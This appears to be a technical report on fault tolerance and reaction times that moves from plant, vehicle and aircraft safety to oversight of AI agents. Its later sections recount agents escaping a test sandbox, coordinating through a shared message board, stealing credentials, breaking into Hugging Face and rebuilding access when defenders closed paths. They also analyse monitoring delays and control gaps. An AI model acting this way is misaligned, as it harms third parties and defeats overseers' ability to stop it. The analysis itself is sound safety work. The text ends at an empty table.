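Carmakers could once rely on a mechanical connection or a driver when electronics failed. Automated driving has neither, and *Markov Chain-based Reliability Analysis for Automotive Fail-Operational Systems* argues that today's fail-safe systems will not suffice for it and that steering and brakes need redundancy. The second edition of ISO 26262 added guidance on fault tolerance in 2018, including for functions whose loss is itself dangerous. UL expects the third edition to cover systems that keep operating after a fault.

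False alarms can be dangerous in a system that relies on redundancy. In an ordinary safety function, a false alarm stops the process and interrupts production. In a car that depends on its steering system, a false alarm that shuts down a healthy channel removes the backup and starts emergency operation. If both channels respond to the same false alarm, the car loses its steering although nothing has broken. Designers therefore have to limit how sensitive the shutdown is, because a watchdog that is set too tightly is itself a hazard.

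The channels also need separate power supplies, like the two light curtains. A project sheet from the University of Stuttgart notes that even a safe stop needs sensors to see the road, computers to plan a path, and electronic brakes and steering to follow it, all of which run on the vehicle's electrical system. Stolte and colleagues describe an emergency stop system called Safe Halt, for which the normal driving software prepares an emergency path with a maximum speed profile. Such a path can help a car whose planning software has just failed, but the car still needs power to follow it. If both steering motors were on one battery circuit, a single broken connection would prevent the planned emergency operation from starting.

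## When a person is part of the safety function

Manufacturers can state how fast a valve or steering motor responds, but nobody can do the same for a person. Many safety functions still depend on someone to notice an alarm and shut a valve, or to take hold of a steering wheel. Engineers therefore allow people a minimum time to respond. If a fault leaves less time than that, the safety calculation ignores the person.

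### From the alarm to the action

The alarm management standard IEC 62682 divides a person's response into detecting, diagnosing and responding (IEC, 2014), and its second edition has a clause on the allowable response time (IEC, 2022). According to exida's *Alarm Management*, an alarm in this sense has to alert the operator to a problem that requires a timely response, so a message that a pump has stopped as planned is not an alarm.

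*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out the whole sequence as a timeline with seven points.

| Point | What happens |
|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs the safety system |
| T1 | An alarm tells the operator |
| Tp | The operator has noticed the alarm, diagnosed the fault and planned a response |
| T2 | Earliest time at which the safety case may count on the operator to act |
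| Tc | The operator has finished acting |
| T3 | Latest time at which the safety system can start and still succeed |
| T4 | The plant is safe |

The operator has to act between T1 and T3, because the sensors take up the time from T0 to T1 and the plant takes up the time from T3 to T4. In the invented reactor that lost its cooling, an operator would have 6 minutes after the temperature alarm to work out what had happened and open the quench valve.

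### Ten minutes or more for an alarm

Process companies usually set their own minimum for the time between the alarm and the point of no return. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a practitioner's guide from The Petro Solutions, gives 10 to 15 minutes as typical for an operator who can act from the control room, for example by moving a remotely operated valve. Someone who has to walk to the valve may need considerably longer. The guide also calls for the site to be staffed at all times and for the operator not to be busy with another critical task, such as unloading a tanker.

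By this measure, no company would count on an operator to save the reactor after the temperature alarm. A flow meter on the coolant line would sound an alarm much earlier and leave the operator about 13 minutes, which meets a 10-minute minimum but not a 15-minute one. If the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, even the flow alarm leaves less than 8 minutes, so the quench has to be automatic.

An operator who has enough time to respond can be given limited credit as a safeguard. Many companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which engineers list the independent safeguards against an accident and multiply their probabilities of failure. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, a conference paper, describes a tool that estimates how long a person takes to respond to the alarm, decide and act, then uses those times to calculate how likely the person is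 to fail. The tool shows whether the alarm qualifies for one credit, a failure probability of 1 in 10, but does not cover two credits, or 1 in 100.

According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with reducing it by a factor of up to 100. The larger figure is hard to believe for most alarms. The automatic shut-off in the earlier pressure vessel example failed on more than 5 demands in 100 with yearly testing, so a person credited with a factor of 100 would have to be more than five times as dependable as the shut-off.

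The credit also has to cover the equipment the person relies on. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the output elements as parts of one function. If the operator fails 1 time in 10 and the equipment 1 time in 50, the function fails about 12 times in 100. That is worse than 1 in 10, so the function would not qualify for the one credit that the operator alone seemed to justify.

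Even ample time does not guarantee that an operator will respond. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) analyses a plant that pumps liquid from storage spheres to a vaporiser, where an operator has to switch spheres before one runs low. It gives no credit to the ordinary level gauge and its alarm, because the accident starts with the operator failing to act on them. A second alarm, driven by the safety system's own level transmitter, leaves more than 60 minutes to switch. The consultancy counts this alarm only as a possible layer of protection, provided the operator acts quickly enough, and recommends describing the response in a troubleshooting guide. At Buncefield, staff had more than two hours to respond but no working alarm to alert them.

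### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

Nuclear regulators allow much longer. ONR expects that nobody should need to intervene for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. For faults that develop faster than that, the system should start automatically. ONR also quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives 30 minutes for control room actions and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant as example minimums that the analyst must justify for the particular reactor.

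During these 30 minutes, the safety case gives no credit to the operator, even one who would probably act sooner. Suppose an alarm sounds at minute 2, the crew needs 20 minutes to understand the fault and 10 more to act, and the safety system must start by minute 40. The crew would probably finish at minute 32. But the safety case must assume they begin acting no earlier than minute 32 and finish at minute 42, which misses the deadline. The designers therefore have to make the system start by itself or build the plant so that it can wait longer. If the crew needed 35 minutes to understand the fault, the calculation would use 35 minutes instead of 30.

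ONR admits that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It is based on the idea that people make the most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. The rule requires designers to provide enough automatic protection, such as a large enough volume of cooling water, to carry the plant through that period. It is therefore little guide to how fast a trained crew can act, and ONR asks for realistic times in estimates of the overall risk.

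Even so, regulators count the 30 minutes from different moments. The Western European regulators' association, WENRA, counts from the initiating event, and ONR counts from when the operator is told. If an alarm came 5 minutes after a pipe broke, WENRA's period would end 30 minutes after the break and ONR's would end 35 minutes after it.

ONR accepts shorter times for some simple tasks. A crane driver might get credit for reacting to an alarm well within 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop the crane. ONR also looks for an unambiguous signal, no competing demands, the necessary equipment nearby, and clear feedback that the action worked.

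### Ten seconds for a driver

Cars that drive themselves on motorways may hand control back to the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver. The first version, which took effect in January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

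When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. It must make the warning more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system keeps driving for at least 10 seconds after the demand, then starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop.

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at the normal limit for the manoeuvre, 4 metres per second squared, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. Unless it slowed down earlier, the car would have to alert its driver at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway.

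This sequence does not rely on the driver to take over within 10 seconds. The driver gets at least that long before the car stops by itself, except that after a severe failure the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. The steering fault in the earlier example would have become dangerous after 0.62 seconds, too soon for a driver given 10 seconds to respond, so the backup steering motor had to prevent that.

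The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver can respond. It looks for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and it treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. After a driver falls asleep, the car could therefore travel for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds or more before it starts to stop. A sleeping driver resembles a latent fault, and the checks limit how long it can go undetected.

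### The four seconds assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A false reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. The FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator, listed this among the safety issues when it reviewed the aircraft's return to service.

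Boeing counted on the pilots to correct MCAS if it acted by mistake. Guidance for test flights often assumes 1 second to recognise a malfunction and 3 seconds to react. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions, manufacturers seem to use these times as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over 1 degree in 4 seconds, which a pilot should easily overcome.

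Two aircraft crashed within five months, about 12 and 6 minutes after takeoff according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The flight data in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) show how far events differed from what the safety assessment assumed. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than the right. From takeoff, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. Then MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected it with the electric trim switches, and about 5 seconds later MCAS did it again. It acted more than 20 times in the last 6 minutes of the flight. The crew did not fully correct the last few inputs, and all 189 people on board died.

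On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the first MCAS input lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to correct the trim about 3 seconds after it ended. That was about 12 seconds after the malfunction began, three times the assumed 4 seconds. By then the stabilizer had moved about 2.4 degrees, and he corrected only part of that movement. The crew later appear to have used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, while the aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the motor was evidently reconnected, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

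A faster first correction would not have been enough, because MCAS could act again 5 seconds after the pilot released the trim switches. To end the danger, the crew had to restore the balance with electric trim and then disconnect the trim motor. According to JATR, a crew that disconnected the motor too early had to turn a wheel by hand, which takes more force at higher speeds and with a larger imbalance. The design accounted for the time to a first response, but not for the time pilots needed to find the right procedure and complete it in the right order.

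After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered flight manual changes that told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. This gave crews better instructions but still relied on the crews to protect against a false MCAS activation, and the second crash came four months later.

The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabilizer without simulating the sensor failure that caused the movement on the real flights. The test pilots felt the nose drop but did not get the shaking control column or the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the crews had. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider all the alerts and develop tested methods for checking such assumptions. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in AINonline's *Test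 Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would.

JATR found no studies to support the figure. The 3 seconds go back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and what to do, unlike a crew on a routine flight. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second, so nobody had to show that 1 second was long enough. JATR recommended basing the times on scientific studies that take surprise into account, and asked the FAA to review Boeing's 4 seconds.

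### What slows people down

Alarms help people notice a fault, but many at once make it harder to diagnose. Research that the NTSB cites found that competing alerts can exceed a person's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. The NTSB compares the MAX accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. French investigators concluded that the sequence of failure messages kept the crew from quickly working out that the speed sensors were blocked.

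People also respond more slowly to rare events, because they get little practice with them and training usually tells them what to expect. In a NASA study that JATR cites, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave each of 18 airline pilots three emergencies that all such pilots have to practise, both in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form. In the familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way. When the event came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. JATR adds that recognition and reaction times were substantially longer than in the FAA guidance, even for expected events. Eighteen pilots are too few to establish a safe maximum, but their responses varied too much to be assigned a fixed time of 4 seconds.

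JATR also cites FAA studies in which private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

People who monitor a system for long periods check it less closely when it almost never fails, as the Uber operator did when she looked towards her phone. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on artificial intelligence in nuclear plants, expects operators to do less of the work themselves and more monitoring and review. He asks whether someone can still step in after a long time with nothing to do, and whether people who have only ever monitored will have the skill, but he offers no measurements. If his concerns are justified, operators take longer to respond as automation becomes more reliable, and a response time measured at an older plant could underestimate the time needed at a newer one.

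### When a person may be counted

The four settings allow very different times, and they also differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Setting | Time allowed | Clock starts | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plant, action from the control room | 10 to 15 minutes | Alarm | Other independent layers have to work |
| British nuclear plant | About 30 minutes | Alarm | Automatic systems protect the plant for that period |
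| Automated lane keeping | At least 10 seconds | Transition demand | The car stops itself |
| 737 MAX, as assumed | 4 seconds | Malfunction | MCAS keeps pushing the nose down |

Only the 737 MAX lacked both an automatic response and a realistic time for a human one. ONR quotes a general rule from the International Atomic Energy Agency that a fault requiring prompt and reliable action needs an automatic response. When action is less urgent, designers may rely on a person if there is enough time between detection and the required action, and if operators have adequate procedures. They must also consider how an operator could make matters worse by misreading the fault. ONR warns that time may not be the main influence on whether someone succeeds, since training, the layout of the controls and clear procedures matter too.

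Bye argues that people have to stay in the loop around the clock because some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong and unpredicted events will keep happening. An automatic function deals only with the faults its designers anticipated.

Some of the best evidence for his view comes from the 737 MAX. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same false sensor reading. After several nose-down inputs, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. The captain switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off for good. They flew the rest of the way with manual trim and landed. JATR found that Boeing had removed information about MCAS from the draft operating manual, so these pilots dealt with a fault in a function that their manual did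 not describe. But the next crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and crashed, so a designer cannot count on every crew to respond as the first one did.

People can therefore be valuable in a safety system without being credited with a fast response. Under ONR's rules, operators may start a safety system early or try to restore a failed one during the first 30 minutes, although the safety case does not depend on their doing so. They should not be able to switch off a safety system while a protection signal still requires it.

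That last restriction would have been fatal on the earlier Lion Air flight, because the crew survived by switching off an automatic function that was responding to a false signal. Cooling or shutting down a nuclear reactor without need usually does little harm, so it makes sense to stop a confused operator from interfering, but pushing an aircraft's nose down without need is dangerous. Before deciding whether a person may overrule the machine, designers have to know whether an unneeded automatic action or a mistaken override would do more damage, and how much time would be left to correct the more damaging mistake.

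## What the available time means for an AI agent

The terms from the plant and vehicle standards apply to an AI agent with a few changes. The fault occurs when the agent starts an action outside its instructions or authority. The hazardous event occurs when it is too late to prevent the action's effect or to undo it without unacceptable loss. The available time is the interval between the two. The safety function is whatever oversees the agent, whether software, a person or both.

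Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare supplier payments for a manager to approve. At 14:00 the agent starts to make a payment itself, which takes 3 minutes to fill in. The bank sends out transfers once a day at 16:00, and the company can cancel them until then, so the available time is 2 hours. A monitor reads the agent's log once an hour and takes 5 minutes to judge it, and an employee then needs 20 minutes to cancel the transfer. The handling time is therefore at most 85 minutes, which is within the 2 hours. If the bank instead sent transfers instantly, the money would leave at 14:03, and the employee could be 82 minutes too late.

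Even with the slower bank, the available time can be 3 minutes instead of 2 hours, because the agent could start at 15:57 and finish just in time for the 16:00 batch. As with the FTTI, the shortest time counts, and that is 3 minutes with either bank.

This kind of fault can occur without anything in the agent breaking. The servers respond, the log keeps recording, and every command the agent sends is valid. Diagnostic tests for broken equipment would find nothing wrong, just as Uber's system reported no failure before the crash in Tempe. The safety function has to compare each action with the limits the company has set for the agent, so the company has to write those limits down.

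The company also has to decide in advance what counts as undoing an action. It can make a stolen password worthless within minutes by changing it, but that does not undo anything the thief has already done with it, such as reading a list of customers.

### One agent with six deadlines

The available time depends on the type of action and its setting. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by the non-profit Partnership on AI, classifies payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages as irreversible, and work in a sandbox (a test environment separated from real systems) as reversible. These are good first guesses, but a company can restore a deleted record if it has kept a copy, and work in a sandbox is reversible only if the agent stays inside. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face,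 a platform where developers share AI models and data.

European law leads to a similar way of sorting agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. The agent's internal design matters little, because most agents share the same one. The paper advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The inventory is meant for working out legal duties, but it would also be a sensible starting point for working out available times, much as a hazard analysis is for a car.

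The table gives invented times for one agent, running on one model, that goes beyond its authority in different ways.

| What the agent does | Point of no return | Available time |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a wrong figure in a private draft | The user relies on the figure in a meeting | 2 days |
| Overwrites customer records at noon, when the company keeps nightly backups for 30 days | The company can no longer restore the last good backup | 29 days |
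| Overwrites the same records, but a billing program reads them at 18:00 | The program charges customers the wrong amounts | 6 hours |
| Sends a confidential price to a customer by email | The email leaves the company's server | Seconds |
| Publishes a software package that contains a secret key | A stranger downloads the package | Minutes on average, perhaps one second |
| Enters another company's system | The agent reads private data | Seconds or minutes |

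The available time in the second row also depends on how long the repair takes. The last good backup dates from midnight, so the company deletes it 29.5 days after the mistake. If restoring the records takes half a day, which is the process lag here, the work has to start within 29 days. Restoring the backup would also erase everything customers had changed since it was made, so the loss grows every day and might become unacceptable within a week. If the agent also had permission to delete backups, it could make recovery impossible within a minute.

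A published package may do no harm for a while. If strangers download it 200 times a day, the first download comes after about 7 minutes on average, but the designer must assume it comes at once. A similar fault occurred in OpenAI's systems on 9 July, when an agent placed its own software image under a trusted name in an internal store. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload fetched the image. Like a brake failure on an empty motorway, the fault caused no hazardous event, but the next workload to request the image could have run it.

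The draft in the first row is safe only because one person can open it. On 12 May, an OpenAI agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in a software store shared by many agents, asking others to upload the file. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and agents gradually came to use the store as a message board. Writing a small file was an ordinary action, but in a shared store it could influence agents that had no connection to the first agent's task.

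### Speed, numbers and small steps

The model affects the available time in one respect, because a faster agent reaches the point of no return sooner, just as a car with a stronger engine reaches a pedestrian crossing sooner. A company that gives an agent a faster model therefore has to recalculate its oversight deadlines, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that took place over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. An employee who spent one minute judging each action would need 37 eight-hour shifts to review them all. The actions came in bursts with pauses between them, and the average covers a group of agents, so a single agent would have taken longer between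 its own steps.

Running many agents shortens the time further, because only one of them has to succeed. If an agent has a 1% chance each hour of finding a way past its limits, it will take about 100 hours on average to find one. A hundred agents searching independently would take about 1 hour on average for the first to succeed. Agents built on the same model may all try the same things, which would slow the search, but they can also share what they learn.

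The agents in the July attack shared their findings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR says that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. An estimate of the available time based on tests of a single agent would have been too long.

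Small steps can also add up to a serious loss. Suppose that an agent may give refunds of up to €10 without approval, and it starts to refund customers who have not complained. No single refund matters much, so the company decides that the hazardous event occurs when the total reaches €1,000. The calculation is the same as for a tank that fills at a steady rate:

available time = acceptable total ÷ (loss per step × steps per minute)

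At two refunds a minute, the company has 1,000 ÷ (10 × 2) = 50 minutes. If twenty agents make the same mistake at once, it has 2.5 minutes. A monitor that checks each agent separately against the €1,000 limit would raise no alarm until the company had lost almost €20,000. The limit therefore has to apply to the agents' combined losses, which requires a monitor that tracks all of them.

### A migration that stops halfway

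The goods lift's safe state was standing still, but an agent stopped in the middle of a task can leave behind a situation more dangerous than the fault that led someone to stop it.

Suppose an agent is moving a million customer accounts from an old database to a new one. It copies 10,000 accounts a minute and deletes each from the old database as it goes, so the job takes 100 minutes. After 40 minutes it also starts to delete old security logs, which nobody asked it to do, and a monitor halts it. The logs are safe, but 400,000 accounts are in the new database and 600,000 in the old one. The company's website still reads only the old database, so 400,000 customers cannot log in. By the definitions of Stolte and colleagues, the agent is fail-safe but the migration is fail-unsafe.

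The company can return to a safe state by moving the accounts back, which would take 40 minutes at the same speed, or by finishing the migration, which would take 60. If the monitor had halted the agent at minute 80, moving them back would take 80 minutes and finishing would take 20. Either way, an engineer first has to find out from the log which accounts the agent moved, and the company may not want to let the same agent complete the job.

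Meanwhile, the company can show customers a maintenance page, which serves as emergency operation. Suppose it can keep the page up for 90 minutes before it loses too many orders, and the engineer needs 30 minutes to read the log. Including that time, moving the accounts back takes 70 minutes, while finishing the migration takes 90 and leaves no margin. From the start, the calculation should include how long the company can tolerate this interim state and how long it takes to find someone who understands the database.

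The agent could avoid most of the problem by copying all the accounts without deleting any, after which the company could switch the website to the new database in one step. If a monitor halted the agent any time before the switch, the old database would still be complete and the website would still work. The company would have to pay for two sets of records for a while and recopy any accounts that customers changed in the meantime, but a halt would be a safe state for most of the task. Reordering the work doesn't help when the harm comes from entering a system or reading data, because the harm occurs before the task is finished.

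### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards that its public products use and relied on the sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. METR found that the agents most likely to look for a way to cheat were usually those that OpenAI had unintentionally given an impossible task. The times below come mainly from the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

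| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach a public website from the test environment |
| 9 July, 08:30 | An agent runs code in an outside customer's system on the cloud service Modal |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that one of them found in public |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
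| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about other activity by its agents |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises the likely connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |

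The available time, counted from the first access to the internet on 8 July, was 32 hours and 24 minutes if the deadline is when an agent ran code in an outsider's system, or 76 hours and 32 minutes if it is when Hugging Face lost its first data. OpenAI's alert came 11 days and 12 hours after that first access, and its first stop came about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI took nearly four times as long as even the later deadline allowed.

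The available time is much shorter if it is counted from the first step aimed at Hugging Face's servers. An agent prepared the dataset for the attack at 03:12 on 11 July, 86 minutes before the server returned internal data, and uploaded it at 04:35, 3 minutes before. A daily review of the logs could have caught the internet access in time, but almost certainly not the upload. As with the flow meter on the reactor's coolant line, most of the available time comes from watching for an earlier event.

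The available time also depends on which event is chosen as the end point. Hugging Face could revoke the credentials that the agents had taken, so that part of the damage was reversible until someone used them, but it could not undo the copying of four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) carries an account that limits the customer content involved to five datasets, apparently related to the tests. A company that treated only the loss of source code as hazardous would have had until 13 July to intervene, long after the agents had gained control over parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

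OpenAI did not end the intrusion. METR reports that many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July and that it does not know why so many stopped then. Tom's Hardware, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, detection two days before would fall on Saturday 11 July, which fits "earlier this week" only loosely. The hour of detection remains unclear.

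A two-day response would have been too slow to prevent some of the damage. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code in one place at Hugging Face to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, so blocking one path did not achieve a safe state. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place over a weekend, which suggests that the earlier alerts were slower.

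When an agent harms another organisation, the reaction time includes the time taken to notify that organisation. OpenAI could stop its own agents, but only Hugging Face could revoke its users' credentials and rebuild its servers. The agents shared the 14 user credentials about 19 hours before the first loss of data, so a warning that afternoon could have given Hugging Face time to act. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the first loss. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the incident affected OpenAI's data.

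OpenAI and Hugging Face corroborate much of each other's account of the attack. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files, and its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. The evidence for OpenAI's response is weaker because those times come from OpenAI alone. METR mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July, and checking OpenAI's report was outside its scope. METR also warns that its reconstructed times may contain small errors. It dates the start of the agents' main message board to the evening of 8 July, whereas OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01. OpenAI is probably counting an earlier board, which METR places about five hours before the main one.

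### Warnings before July

OpenAI noticed parts of this behaviour around 26 May, more than six weeks before Hugging Face lost any data. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the same kind of test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. The agents had gained administrator access to the shared software store on 26 June. Responders found that access on 5 July, after the store had broken down under the agents' activity, and took the store offline. They brought up a rebuilt version at 01:16 on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild.

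In June, detection was fairly quick but no stop followed, so the handling time never ended. In July, OpenAI stopped the activity and fixed the flaws it knew about, then restarted the tests in conditions that were not yet safe. It says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. At Buncefield, similarly, a gauge had stuck repeatedly for months before the overflow.

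### The hours after the alert of 19 July

The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were still active inside OpenAI's own systems. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, shortly after 5 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring. At 15:59, they gained full control of a server. At 17:34, agents solved a challenge in the way the test intended. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert and almost 3 hours after the agents had read the secrets.

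OpenAI had detected this fault before the secrets were lost, so a reaction within 2 hours and 40 minutes would have prevented the loss. The early hour may explain part of the delay, though OpenAI does not say so. Engineers would reject a car safety mechanism that detected a steering fault in time but then took twice the remaining time to switch off the motor.

Stopping the tests was only the first step towards a safe state. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI also rebuilt the affected servers and blocked the test from running. It publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. In a 29 July update, OpenAI (2026) said outside advisers were helping it check what the models had done.

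Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model from those in the earlier attack, but they found key material and code that the earlier agents had stored, and used both to regain administrator access. A company that halts an agent therefore also has to find and remove what the agent stored, or another agent can continue from there. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all workloads using the family of research models were shut down. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

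## How long it takes to notice and stop an AI agent today

On 19 July, OpenAI began to stop its agents more than five hours after an alert had reached its staff. The routine monitoring that AI companies otherwise rely on also takes time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) puts one monitoring delay at about 30 minutes, starting only when the agent has finished its work.

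### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent that engineers at a composite AI company use on the company's own software. They based the company on the safety frameworks and reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws such as California's SB 53. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the AI's changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. In this report's terms, the handling time then exceeds the available time.

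At the composite company, one AI model reads the record of each session, including the agent's reasoning and commands. A second stage filters and summarises what the model flags, and a small team reads a minority of the cases. Engineers also review the agent's code before it joins the shared codebase. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and passed on about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months, or six or seven a day. Anthropic reported that its reviewers could read roughly thirty summaries a week.

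Both companies described this monitoring as offline, meaning the review happens after the session. The 30-minute figure comes from OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. Carlucci and colleagues cite no such figure for Anthropic.

They used three methods from safety engineering to find out whether an agent could still get out of hand. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks what happens if it is missing, wrong, too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. Applying STPA to the oversight team's command to shut down an agent shows that the command can come after the agent has produced something harmful.

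This can happen without any component failing. The company's decision procedure may take too long, or the warning may get stuck on its way to the team or get lost among routine data. Automatic systems may also have already passed on the agent's output. In that case, stopping the agent does not undo the harm, because a program already running on the company's servers keeps running without the agent.

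The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for accidents that arise from ordinary variation while every part works as designed. Applied here, it shows that the monitor's score may arrive after a reviewer has approved and merged the agent's code, so the reviewer decides from the code, the developer's endorsement and the agent's own explanation. The delay can also grow as engineers use the agent more, because the same analysts have more sessions to review. A delay measured in March may therefore be too low an estimate by December.

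Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) compares published plans with what a complete control system would need. The public documents name an executive who may allow a model into internal use before its full audit, but they name nobody with the authority to pause or restrict it afterwards. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have such a person without saying so. If a company has none, its reaction time includes the time needed to find someone willing to give the order.

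They also propose that the delay of the oversight must be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity". An engineer could not test this as written, because it compares a time with a speed. It would be better to compare the delay with the available time of each action. Their fallback requirement is more practical. If the agent acts too fast for its oversight, the company has to slow it down or hold back its outputs until the oversight catches up.

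The study shows how a stop can come too late, but not how often this happens. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data from any company and declined to rank the hazards. They used a language model to propose about 250 scenarios, which they checked, and they expect other analysts would have drawn the system differently.

### From the harmful step to the stop

Suppose the harmful step is the first thing an agent does in a two-hour session.

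| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes the session | 120 min | Assumption |
| The monitoring system reviews the session | 30 min | OpenAI's figure, as Carlucci and colleagues report it |
| A person judges the alert | 20 min | Assumption |
| The stop command takes effect | 1 min | Assumption |
| Total | 171 min | |

The only published input is the 30 minutes, and it is not the largest. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different totals.

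| Change to the example | Total |
|---|---|
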